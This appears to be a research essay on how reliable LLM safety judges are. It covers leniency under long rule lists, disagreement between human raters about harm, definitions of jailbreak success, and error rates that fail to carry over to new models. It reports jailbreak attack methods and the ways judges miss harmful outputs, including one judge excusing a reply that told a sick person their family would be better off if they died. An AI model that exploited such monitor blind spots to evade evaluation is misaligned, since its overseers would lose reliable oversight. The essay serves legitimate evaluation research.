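In one conversation, a parent asked whether a 10-year-old could safely take melatonin to sleep. The AI said it was generally safe and suggested trying it for a few weeks. When Claude Haiku 5.5 was given only the rule against giving regulated advice, it judged that this reply broke the rule, but it found no violation when given all 57 rules.

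Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules showed a statistically significant change, nearly always towards leniency. Many of the largest changes involved rules about style, such as "Be concise and conversational". But all six judges also became less likely to find violations of a safety-critical rule that forbids a model to pursue objectives other than those it was given.

The judges had interpreted the individual rules differently. When they had to list a verdict for every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict was almost always consistent with the list, so they were not simply failing to add up their own verdicts.

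Liao and colleagues see the leniency as a danger, because it can turn a strict rule into a weak one. Some of their examples support this, such as one in which the judge Olmo 3 excused a response that told a sick person their family would be better off if they died. But the study has no correct answers to compare the verdicts with, so the judges may instead have been too strict when they were given one rule at a time. Suppose a response breaks no rules, and a judge wrongly flags each separate rule 2% of the time. It will flag about 4% of such responses at least once if there are two rules, and 68% if there are 57. If the same judge correctly passes all of these responses when given the full list, its inconsistency rate will rise steeply as the list grows.

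A judge's error rate depends on whether it is asked about a single rule or a full policy. If evaluators validate a judge on single rules and then use it with a full policy, they will probably underestimate how many violations it misses.

Liao and colleagues tried several remedies:

- **Changing the prompt.** Requiring a verdict on every rule reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two.
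- **Stating which rules take priority.** Restoring OpenAI's original ranking of the rules helped three judges and made two worse.
- **Training the judge.** They rewarded Google's Gemma 4 when its verdict on the full list matched its own earlier verdicts on single rules. Inconsistency on new conversations fell from 71% to 38%.
- **Rewriting the rules.** An automated system searched for ambiguous cases and revised the rules to settle them. The two best versions made 18% and 21% of conversations consistent, while making about 4% inconsistent. Both added explicit priorities and exemptions.

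Training and rewriting improved consistency the most, but that doesn't show that the judge became more accurate. A judge that answered "no" to everything would be perfectly consistent. Liao and colleagues say they could equally well have trained Gemma the other way, so that its single-rule verdicts matched its verdicts on the full list. Rewriting also changes the policy, since a new exemption can permit what used to be a violation. Each remedy produces a new judge that needs its own accuracy test.

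### How much freezing solves

A defender of black-box testing can reply that accuracy tests are enough if evaluators freeze the whole configuration and disclose it. Fingerprint examiners each apply their own standards, but a frozen judge applies the same weights and instructions to every output. Evaluators don't have to state the judge's threshold, because the measured error rate applies to that exact configuration.

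This reply answers much of the objection. It identifies the procedure that produced the error rate, and evaluators can easily check that they are still following it by comparing the logged model version, prompt and settings with the ones they tested. The remaining variation between runs is usually small, and evaluators can measure it by repeating the test. Disclosure also lets other researchers run the same judge. Yang and colleagues also want evaluators to report how many verdicts the parser could read and what it did with the rest.

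Freezing a judge model is harder when another company runs it. Ayyagari planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. Evaluators can avoid this by using a model whose weights they can download and keep. They may still want to switch to newer models, which may be better judges.

Retesting after an update takes fairly little work, because evaluators can reuse outputs that people have already labelled. Suppose that, on 300 harmful outputs, the new version misses six that the old one caught and catches none that the old one missed. A split that uneven would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse. But a rise in the false negative rate from 1% to 2% would add only about three misses, which is too few to distinguish from chance.

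Freezing also doesn't explain why a judge is accurate, and the continuum view is most persuasive on this point. An evaluator who adds ten rules to a frozen prompt has no error rate for the new version. Research on how judges respond to such changes can at least help the evaluator decide what to check first. Based on the Princeton study, that would be whether the judge now misses violations it used to catch.

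## Whether there is a right answer to measure a judge against

Measuring an error rate requires a right answer for every item in the test, even when the judge's model, prompt and settings are fixed. Forensic researchers make the test items themselves, so when two examiners disagree about a bullet, the researchers can tell which examiner is wrong.

Evaluators can usually compare a judge only with the opinions of raters who applied a definition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the criterion for a successful attack from the judge that stands in for it. Evaluators want to know whether an output meets the criterion, but they can rarely observe this directly. Human labels also stand in for the criterion, and how well they do so depends on what people are labelling.

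### Truthfulness with and without a reference answer

Truthfulness is closest to the forensic case when testers have a reference answer. The two raters in the study of warm and empathetic models, for example, disagreed on only about 4% of answers. A reference doesn't settle every case, because a reply can hedge or add a false detail to a correct answer. The reference can also be wrong, and testers who treat it as the truth won't find the mistake.

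Without a reference answer, there is still a right answer, but the raters may not know it. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in its own labelling. An annotator with programming experience could judge whether code would work, but might accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country.

Agreement between raters is weak evidence of truth unless they looked things up, because raters who share a misconception will mark the same false answer as true. An accurate judge can then appear to make errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are false, but two raters both recognise the same 60 and mark the other 940 answers true. A judge that flags all of the 100 false answers, and only those, will appear to have 40 false positives among the 940, a rate of 4.3%, when its real rate is zero.

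More research can fix these labels. For harm, raters can know all the relevant facts and still disagree.

### How often people agree about harm

Several recent studies had people label outputs for harm and published their methods. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, asked two people whether each response complied with a malicious intent. For *UDHRBench*, experts compared responses with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), in *DisaBench*, studied harm to disabled people, such as advice that puts a blind user in danger. They used four annotators with personal experience of disability, two of whom labelled each response without knowing which model had written it.

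Other studies measured agreement on whether a request is harmful. *SalamahBench* (2026) used Arabic requests, and *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used borderline requests that a strong safety classifier had misclassified.

| Study | What people labelled | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UDHRBench* | Responses | 4,496 | not given | 0.80 |
| Mishra and colleagues | Responses | 1,050 | 92.6% | 0.66 |
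| Kim and colleagues | Responses | 525 | 72.8% | 0.31 (average) |
| *SalamahBench* | Requests | 500 | 94.4% | 0.82 |
| *Paved with True Intents* | Requests | 225 | not given | 0.55 |

How much people agree about requests is a poor predictor of how much they agree about outputs, because a model can answer a clearly harmful request in a way that is hard to classify.

The human rights figure suggests that a written standard helps. But the experts who labelled the responses had also written the questions, so they may have had a shared outlook that other experts lack. Plenty of people who support the Declaration would reject the experts' labels on one question, which asked whether police should patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics. Three of the four models said yes, and the experts labelled all three responses as misaligned with human rights because heavier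 policing produces more arrests, which then seem to justify it.

How a study resolves disagreement between annotators can greatly affect its main figure. In *DisaBench*, the two annotators disagreed on 143 of the 525 responses, and a fifth person decided those cases, calling 57 harmful and 86 safe, which gave an overall harm rate of 23.6%. The rate would have been 12.8% if that person had called every disputed response safe, and 40% if they had called every one harmful. The three tested models ranked in the same order whether Kim and colleagues counted only the agreed responses or all of them.

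Agreement also depends on which model wrote the outputs. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that allows many raters), was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. They disagreed most often about whether a response was a full refusal or a harmless reply, which matters little if evaluators only want to know whether it was harmful. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also found that ratings varied more for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-5 than for GPT-4o. An evaluator therefore can't assume that people will agree about a new model's outputs as often as they did about an older one's.

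Some disagreements are ordinary mistakes. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), one of the two annotators did not know certain obscure harmful terms but could have looked them up. Other cases stayed ambiguous, and after discussion the annotators labelled them non-harmful. That convention is reasonable, but it means that a judge's decision to flag one of those outputs counts as a false positive. Passing the same output would be a false negative under the opposite convention.

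### Compliance or real help

Many disagreements about harm come from different definitions of a successful attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) lists four: the output violates a policy, the model does not refuse, the output gives useful help towards a prohibited goal, or someone shows that the task was completed. It adds that one definition may not suit every harm. Instructions for a crime may need to be correct to be dangerous, while a harassing message can do harm just by existing.

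Researchers often don't state which definition of harm they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave) and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

Changing the definition can change a judge's error rates even if all its verdicts stay the same. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests. It refuses 600, gives useless instructions for 150, such as a recipe for an explosive that could not explode, and gives working instructions for 250. A judge labels all 1,000 responses.

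| Response | Number | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 600 | 12 |
| Useless instructions | 150 | 120 |
| Working instructions | 250 | 240 |

If any compliance is harmful, only the 600 refusals are acceptable. If only real help is harmful, the useless instructions are acceptable too.

| Measure | Any compliance is harmful | Only real help is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harm | 40% | 25% |
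| False positive rate | 12/600 = 2.0% | 132/750 = 17.6% |
| False negative rate | 40/400 = 10.0% | 10/250 = 4.0% |
| Agreement with the labels | 94.8% | 85.8% |

The judge looks strict under one definition and lenient under the other, and statistical correction cannot show which definition is right. The judge flagged 37.2% of the responses. The Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this to exactly 40% with the error rates from one definition and exactly 25% with those from the other.

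Two people following the same guidelines can differ by a similar amount. In the study by Mishra and colleagues, one person labelled 161 of the 1,050 responses harmful and the other labelled 103. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, flagged 163. The published agreement figures are enough to calculate the judge's errors against each person.

| Measure | Against the first person | Against the second person |
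|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 25/889 = 2.8% | 69/947 = 7.3% |
| False negative rate | 23/161 = 14.3% | 9/103 = 8.7% |
| Precision | 138/163 = 84.7% | 94/163 = 57.7% |

The judge agreed with the first person more often than the two people agreed with each other, so it passes the usual test. But either 15% or 42% of its flags are wrong, depending on which person's judgments are treated as correct.

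Wan and colleagues applied eight automated evaluators from published papers to the same responses. One of the researchers labelled 1,040 of the responses, all from two Llama models under a jailbreak attack, and found 48 harmful. Under the written criteria, a response about weapons or hacking counted as harmful if it gave steps, even ones that would not work, while fake news had to be plausibly capable of causing harm. The error rates below are calculated from the published counts for four of the evaluators.

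| Evaluator | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 7/48 = 14.6% | 27/992 = 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3/48 = 6.3% | 20/992 = 2.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21/48 = 43.8% | 6/992 = 0.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35/48 = 72.9% | 45/992 = 4.5% |

The HarmBench classifier missed almost half of the harmful responses, although it matched 97% of the human labels. It checks for an unambiguous example of the requested behaviour. On one of the two models, 14 of its 16 misses were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. An evaluator with a narrower definition of misinformation might agree with the classifier on some of them.

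Some of the errors would be errors under any sensible definition of harm. OpenAI Moderation, which sees only the response, wrongly flagged 34 responses from one model, and 32 of these appear to be refusals, mostly of requests to make bombs or other weapons. All eight evaluators agreed that 918 of the 1,040 responses were acceptable. These clear cases don't help much here, because the evaluators disagreed on 112 responses, including 39 of the 48 harmful ones.

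An evaluation can avoid choosing a single definition by reporting the parts separately. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) gives one figure for how often a model does not refuse and another for how often its answer is correct. A judge could have a separate error rate for each question, and the question of correctness would have right answers that experts can check.

### When more than one label is defensible

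Even with a clear definition, a rater may think that both "harmful" and "safe" are reasonable labels for an output. Most validation studies make the rater choose one, which researchers call forced choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking instead for every label the rater considers defensible, called a response set.

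Forcing raters to choose one label loses information that adding more raters cannot restore. Suppose 30% of raters call an output harmful. This could be because 30% think it is clearly harmful and 70% think it is clearly safe. It could also be because 60% think either label is defensible and pick one at random, while 40% think it is clearly safe. A company that wants to block anything most raters could reasonably call harmful should block the output only in the second case. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can reveal which labels raters find defensible only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several labels seem right, for example by choosing a "maybe" option.

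Forced choice can also lead evaluators to pick the wrong judge. Suppose people find 60 outputs clearly safe, 20 clearly harmful and 20 defensible either way, and label those last 20 safe when they have to choose. Judge A would sort the outputs into the same three groups, but labels the last 20 harmful when it has to choose. Judge B labels them safe, but mislabels ten of the clear outputs. B agrees with people 90% of the time and A only 80%, so an evaluator would normally pick B. If people and judges could give both labels, A would match people on every output.

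Guerdan and colleagues tested this on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and whether a summary is consistent with its source. They picked the judge that did best on a standard measure of agreement, then checked how well it filtered content or estimated how common a property is. In the published version, judges selected using forced choice performed as much as 31% worse than those selected using response sets. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small second from last under forced choice, while Mistral Small ranked first under response sets.

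The 31% is a worst case that depends on an assumption about which labels people would find defensible. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues asked the judges for response sets but had to model the human ones. They varied the chance that a person who rejected a label would also have found it defensible. When that chance was below about 20% to 30%, one forced-choice method did nearly as well as response sets. It compares how human and judge labels are spread across the options, rather than a single label for each output. Measuring how much forced choice distorts the validation of harm judges would require collecting response sets from people on the kind of outputs those judges rate.

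In the experiments, collecting both a forced choice and a response set for only 100 outputs was enough to select judges almost as well as with complete response sets. Giving a response set is more work for each rater, who has to consider every label instead of stopping at the first that fits.

### What could replace rater opinion

**Expert panels** can correct for ignorance and carelessness. If each expert is right 85% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be right 94% of the time and a majority of five 97%. This calculation assumes that there is a right answer. If experts disagree because they define harm differently, a larger panel gives a more stable measure of expert opinion, but the majority can still change if someone else picks the panel. Experts can label real outputs, so panels lose little realism, but the experts often have to decide without seeing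 what a user would do with those outputs.

**Planted violations** come closest to the forensic design. Testers can replace a safe dose with a lethal one, for example, and give the judge both versions in separate prompts. If the judge flags both, it is probably reacting to the topic, as the one in *SARSteer* seemed to do, and if it passes both, it has missed the fault. The design measures false negatives better than false positives, because whether the original was acceptable is still someone's opinion.

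Planted faults, however, tend to be obvious. The experts for *UDHRBench* found that models rarely rejected a right openly. More often, the models' reasoning sounded neutral or scientific but led to a violation, and a tester cannot easily create such reasoning by changing one sentence. Suppose a judge catches 98% of planted faults and of equally obvious real ones, but only 60% of subtle ones. If 30% of the harmful outputs in a real evaluation are subtle, the judge will miss 13.4% of all harmful outputs, although its false negative rate on planted faults was only 2%.

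Testers could make the faults more natural by telling a model to break a particular rule and using whatever it writes. But they would then know only what they had asked for, and someone would have to judge whether the text actually broke the rule.

**Checkable outcomes** don't depend on anyone's opinion. Testers can run a piece of malicious code on an isolated computer, or check the logs to see whether an AI agent sent a file it should not have sent. This shows whether the code worked or the agent sent the file, but not how much the output would help a real attacker. Code that fails because of one wrong line may still save a skilled attacker a week of work, while working code may add little because it is already online. Testers also can't try out instructions for a pathogen, and a harassing message has no such outcome to check.

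All three methods work best for harms that depend on facts. Testers can plant a wrong dose or run an exploit, but neither shows whether a reply to a disabled user is patronising. The *DisaBench* annotators had some of their highest agreement on physical harm, but their kappa for pity was 0.09, barely better than chance.

### How to settle the question for harm

Researchers could test how much of the disagreement comes from vague definitions. They would specify in the criterion how to label useless instructions, jokes and information that is already public. Separate groups of raters would then label the same few hundred outputs, with reference material for any factual claims and the option of marking both labels as defensible. One group should have had no part in writing the criterion.

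If the groups then disagreed on only about 4% of outputs, as people did when they had reference answers, a judge's error rate would be nearly as meaningful for harm as it is for truthfulness. If they still disagreed on a quarter, as in *DisaBench*, a single error rate would mostly reflect whose labels the evaluators had used. Evaluators would then do better to report the error rates on undisputed outputs, the number of disputed outputs, and how many of those the judge flagged. Disagreement will probably vary by kind of harm, with little over weapons and much more over pity.

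Such a test would not show that the criterion was good. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining an undesirable response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". Raters would agree almost perfectly and a judge could have an error rate of zero, but the results would not measure safety. Whether to count useless bomb instructions as harmful is partly a choice about what a safety test is for, and evaluators have to defend that choice separately from the judge's error rate.

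## Whether an error rate carries over to new models and prompts

Evaluators measure a judge's error rates on outputs that people have labelled, then apply those rates to outputs that nobody has labelled. The new outputs often come from a newer model or answer different prompts, and the judge may make more or fewer errors on them. Forensic scientists disagree about a similar practice, in which courts apply the error rates of examiners who took part in a study to examiners who did not.

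### Volunteers and the rest of the field

Khan and Carriquiry (2022), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, report that every black-box study they know of used volunteers, who tend to differ from people who don't volunteer. Some studies also restricted who could take part. For example, the firearms study by Monson and colleagues accepted only qualified examiners who were doing casework, belonged to the Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners, and worked in an accredited US public crime laboratory.

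Examiners can testify without meeting these criteria. Khan and Carriquiry looked up the CVs of 60 firearms experts in a legal database and found that 63.3% were current AFTE members and 65.0% had a public employer, but only 38.3% met both criteria, so most would have been ineligible for the study. The 60 experts were not a random sample, and the database over-represents federal cases, so the share among all testifying examiners could be quite different.

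Monson and colleagues said they designed their study to give a representative estimate for examiners who testify. Khan and Carriquiry reject this description. A sample supports a claim about a whole field if researchers choose its members at random or know enough about the field to adjust for how the sample differs from it. Neither is possible here, because little is known about who examines firearms evidence. Few states set minimum requirements, and two days of training can be enough to qualify someone as an expert witness.

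Suppose that 38.3% of examiners resemble the study's participants and share their false positive rate on bullets, about 0.7%. The field's rate is also 0.7% if the other examiners have that rate, but 2.1% if theirs is 3%. The study's results fit both possibilities equally well. Khan and Carriquiry suspect that the true rate is higher than the measured one, partly because accredited laboratories have to test their examiners' proficiency. That is plausible, but they have no error data for the examiners the study excluded.

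A model-based judge avoids this problem because evaluators can test the same judge they will use. They still have to choose outputs to test it on, and they usually take these from whatever models and prompts they have at hand.

### An audit that put judges near chance

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, provides the most pessimistic evidence about new outputs. They sent 100 harmful requests, chosen at random from the HarmBench test set, to four open models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B). They used five types of attack (direct requests, GCG, GCG-REINFORCE, Best-of-N and PAIR).

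People labelled 6,642 of the outputs on a scale from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful. Instructions that would not work could still count as harmful if the model was trying to comply. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and hired people through the company Labelbox for the rest. They checked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

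They compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges, Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. The main comparison used 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and safe ones for each combination of model and attack, so a judge that guessed would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B.

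Changing the threshold would not have made the judges accurate. The usual threshold-independent measure is the AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random harmful output a higher score than a random safe one. JailJudge's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

Schwinn and colleagues also multiplied the attack success rates by the judge's precision to remove the false positives. This lowered several of the rates considerably, and in one comparison Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful.

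### What the filter did to the audit

These results are weaker evidence against judges than they look, because people labelled only outputs that another judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The researchers filtered the outputs because most attacks fail, and reading thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. But the filter removed the easy safe outputs, on which most judges do well, and every harmful output that StrongREJECT missed.

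This can distort both error rates. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the first judge flags 450 of the harmful outputs and 950 of the safe ones. Suppose also that a second judge tends to make the same mistakes.

| Second judge | All 10,000 outputs | Only the 1,400 flagged by the first judge |
|---|---|---|
| False negative rate | 50/500 = 10.0% | 15/450 = 3.3% |
| False positive rate | 475/9,500 = 5.0% | 380/950 = 40.0% |
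| Accuracy with equal numbers of harmful and safe outputs | 92.5% | 78.3% |

The filter makes the second judge look far too strict and hides most of its misses. But a perfect judge would still score 100% on the filtered outputs, so the audit shows that these four judges were poor at telling StrongREJECT's correct flags from its wrong ones. It cannot show how often they would miss harm or wrongly flag safe outputs in an ordinary evaluation.

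The labels are more informative about StrongREJECT itself. Of the 6,642 flagged outputs, people rated 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only 22% of the flags were right. (These counts imply the reverse of the percentages in the paper's latest version, which gives the harmful share as 78%. The number of outputs also falls as the scores rise from 1 to 5, which fits the counts.) The 22% also depends on the mix of attacks, since some generate thousands of outputs per request and give the judge many chances to flag harmless outputs.

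Other audits show how much a judge's measured accuracy depends on which outputs are selected. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, tested an automatic scorer that flags unsupported factual claims. For one prompt, its precision was 66.7% in a small sample weighted toward difficult cases and 95.8% in a small representative sample. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) oversampled outputs on which judges disagreed, and warns that the proportions in its sample are not estimates of attack success. In that sample of unusually hard cases, GPT-4o was right on 78% of the 132 outputs with a clear human label, and Llama Guard on 77%.

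The choice of judges also limits the audit. All four are older open models built or trained for safety classification, and none is a recent general-purpose model following a detailed rubric. Some of their apparent errors may come from differing definitions of harm. The human scale counts partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, while the HarmBench classifier's definition is narrower.

Schwinn and colleagues suggest keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises average accuracy to 70%. This could make comparisons between attacks more reliable, but an error rate measured on requests chosen for being easy to judge would not carry over to the other 59, let alone to a new set of requests.

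### Why multiplying by precision can mislead

Multiplying the flagged rate by the judge's precision gives the share of outputs that are both flagged and harmful. This share equals the true rate of harmful outputs only if the judge misses none.

Gao (2026) recommends the same correction in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* but warns that it doesn't fix the problem of harmful outputs that a judge misses. Gao compared several judges with human labels on 596 outputs from HarmBench's validation set, which no judge had filtered in this way. The published figures imply that 270 of the outputs (45.3%) were harmful.

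| Judge | Share flagged | Share flagged × precision | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 52.9% | 44.1% | 45.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36.2% | 29.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45.3% |

The correction works well for the HarmBench classifier, which missed only 7 harmful outputs. It makes the estimate worse for the other two classifiers, which already flagged too few outputs as harmful.

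A judge's precision falls as harmful outputs become rarer, even if its error rates stay the same, so evaluators cannot safely assume that precision measured on one model will hold for another.

### Tests of newer judges

Some newer tests avoid the audit's filter, and their results vary widely. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) used StrongREJECT's human-labelled responses. These follow the natural mix of responses to jailbreaks, and 21% of them are harmful. The paper reports F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect judge. Judges given a plain prompt scored between 0.07 and 0.58, depending on the language model. A judge that flagged every response would score 0.35, well above the worst of these. The paper's more elaborate method scored 0.61 to 0.69. The audit's filter therefore cannot be the only reason that judges do badly on jailbreak outputs.

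Stronger models make better judges. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a benchmark of requests about national security and public safety, compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on responses from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On the responses they scored, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.82 and kappas of 0.70 to 0.73. The labelled responses covered only about 20 tasks per tested model, too few to show whether the judges made more errors on some models' responses than on others'.

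Mu's comparison of six jailbreak judges tests more directly whether error rates carry over. Mu ran JADES, the most accurate of the six, with a recent Qwen model on two datasets. One has 400 responses from Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including refusals. The other has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini, without explicit refusals. The error counts below are calculated from the published scores.

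| JADES | Four older models | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 211/400 = 52.8% | 73/330 = 22.1% |
| False negative rate | 20/211 = 9.5% | 6/73 = 8.2% |
| False positive rate | 11/189 = 5.8% | 10/257 = 3.9% |

The base rate more than halved, but the error rates barely changed. Removing the explicit refusals left JADES well above chance, which suggests that the audit's low scores came partly from its judges and from selecting responses that another judge had flagged. But all the tested models are old, so the result is weak evidence of how JADES would do on a current model's outputs.

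### A new base rate or new errors

The two JADES datasets differ mainly in their base rate, which the Rogan-Gladen correction can account for. Applying the error rates from the four older models to GPT-4o mini gives a corrected rate of 20.7%, close to the true 22.1%, but the uncorrected rate of 23.3% was about as close.

If the error rates change, the corrected rate can be far from the true rate. The next table starts with a judge that has a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 10%. In every row, 2% of a new model's outputs are harmful, and the evaluators use these old error rates to correct the flagged rate.

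| What happens on the new model | Flagged | Corrected rate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rates stay the same | 5.7% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| False positive rate rises to 8% | 9.6% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| False negative rate rises to 40% | 5.1% | 1.3% | 2.0% |

The size of the mistake follows from a formula that Fiedler derived, rewritten here so that "positive" means harmful or untrue:

error in the corrected rate = [(1 − true rate) × change in FPR − true rate × change in FNR] / J.

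J is the old sensitivity plus the old specificity, minus one. The false positive rate again matters most when harm is rare, so the main concern is whether the judge flags the new model's safe outputs more often than it flagged the old model's.

On Fiedler's biology questions, the judge, Mistral Large, marked 1.2% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers as wrong, but 25.4% of Gemma 3's. Correcting Gemma 3's result with the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5 gave an estimate that 76% of Gemma 3's answers were wrong, when the true figure was 23%.

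The HarmBench classifier is an even clearer example of error rates that don't carry over. In Gao's test, it wrongly flagged 16.0% of safe outputs and missed 2.6% of harmful ones. On the Llama outputs that Wan and colleagues labelled, it wrongly flagged 0.6% and missed 43.8%. Using the error rates from Gao's test to correct the classifier's verdicts on the Llama outputs would give an estimate that minus 16% of them were harmful. Different definitions of harm explain part of the change in error rates, but the correction fails whatever the cause.

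A negative estimate is a clear sign that the judge's error rates have not carried over. If they had, the judge could not flag a smaller share of outputs than its false positive rate, except by chance. But evaluators cannot count on seeing one, since none of the corrected rates in the table above looks impossible.

### Why safer models may be harder to judge

In practice, a change in the base rate often changes the judge's error rates too. Suppose a judge misses 5% of blatantly harmful outputs and 55% of subtle ones. If 90% of a model's harmful outputs are blatant, the judge misses 10% of the harmful outputs overall. The developer then trains the model to stop producing most of the blatant ones, and 60% of the remaining harmful outputs are subtle. The judge now misses 35% of them, even though its miss rate for each kind is the same as before.

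As a remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for different groups of outputs, such as short and long ones, correcting each group's result, and then combining the results. This requires evaluators to sort the outputs without knowing the true labels. They can sort by length or language, but probably not by subtlety, because recognising subtle harm is what the judge is failing to do.

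A judge's error rate can change with the style of the outputs, even when the content stays the same. *Know Thy Judge* tested commonly used safety judges and found that changing the style of the outputs raised the false negative rate by as much as 24 percentage points on the same dataset. A new model usually has its own style, so a judge tested only on older models could miss a much larger share of the new model's harmful outputs.

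### When only the prompt changes

Changing the prompts can also change a judge's error rates, even if the tested models stay the same. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that do not exist, using six prompts that put different amounts of pressure on them. The scorer used fixed rules for clear cases and sent ambiguous ones to a language model. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer's F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% for one prompt to 33.3% for another.

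Differences in a scorer's error rates between prompts can greatly distort a comparison. With no follow-up pressure, 27 of 48 responses made unsupported claims, compared with 23 of 48 after a neutral request to reconsider, a difference of 8 percentage points. The scorer flagged 34 and 24 responses, respectively, a difference of 21 points. Correcting both counts with the scorer's overall error rates widens the difference to 24 points, because the correction assumes that the false positive rate is the same for both prompts.

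With only 48 responses per prompt, the differences in error rates could be due to chance. Crayton has stronger evidence from 300 matched cases, in which the same model answered the same question under several prompts. Compared with the neutral prompt, expressing certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer, but by only 2.3 points according to the reference labels. Those labels came from another language model, so they may also contain errors.

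Error rates do not always vary with the prompt. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) used Claude to judge responses to harmful requests in several forms, including English, Chinese and a mixture of languages. A person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing Claude's verdicts, and the kappa for unsafe responses was 0.86. The paper describes the judge's reliability as stable across these forms, but with only 55 to 75 labels per language group, it could easily have missed a modest difference in error rates.

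### A sampling plan for a new model

To make a claim about a new model, an evaluator needs human labels on that model's outputs for the prompts and attacks the claim covers. The sample has to include outputs that the judge passed. The audit's sample for StrongREJECT left these out. Evaluators can label a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the passed ones, as long as they choose at random within each group and weight the results by group size.

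Suppose a judge flags 500 of a new model's 10,000 outputs, and evaluators can afford 600 human labels.

| Judge's verdict | Outputs | Labelled at random | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 60 | 150 |
| Passed | 9,500 | 400 | 2 | 47.5 |

The estimated rate is 197.5 out of 10,000, or about 2.0%, with a 95% margin of roughly ±0.7 points. Labelling 600 outputs at random without using the verdicts would give a margin of about ±1.1 points. The estimate does not rely on any earlier error rate, because the judge only sorts the outputs. If the judge sorts them badly, the margin grows but the estimate is still unbiased.

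The same labels give a much less precise estimate of the judge's false negative rate. Two harmful outputs among the 400 labelled unflagged outputs are consistent with anywhere from about 6 to 170 among all 9,500, so the judge may have caught nearly all the harmful outputs or only about half of them. If the evaluators had labelled only flagged outputs, they would have known that about 30% of the flags were correct, but they could not have estimated how many harmful outputs the judge missed.

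Labelling this many outputs for every model is expensive, so evaluators will want to reuse old error rates. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose checking first. Evaluators adjust the judge's scores using labels from one model, then label a small sample from each new model and test whether their average error is still zero. If it isn't, they either readjust the scores or make no claim about the new model's absolute level. In a test on five versions of a chatbot, with GPT-5 providing the reference labels, the check flagged the version designed to be unhelpful, whose adjusted scores were far too high.

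Passing such a check can mean very little if the sample is small. If the judge and the human labels disagree on 6% of outputs, 100 labels will reliably reveal only shifts of about 7 percentage points or more, which is useless for a model with a 2% rate of harm. Detecting a shift of 2 points would take about 1,200 labels. The check also measures only the average, so equal rises in false positives and misses can cancel out. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studied judges' confidence scores across eight subject areas, adds that evaluators could use the same labels to recalibrate the judge for the new task, so a check is worthwhile only if it does better than recalibration.

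A comparison between two prompts should use labels that cover both prompts on the same questions. Crayton calculates that detecting a gap between false positive rates of 2.6% and 33.3% takes about 20 acceptable responses per prompt, while a gap between 20% and 30% takes about 292.

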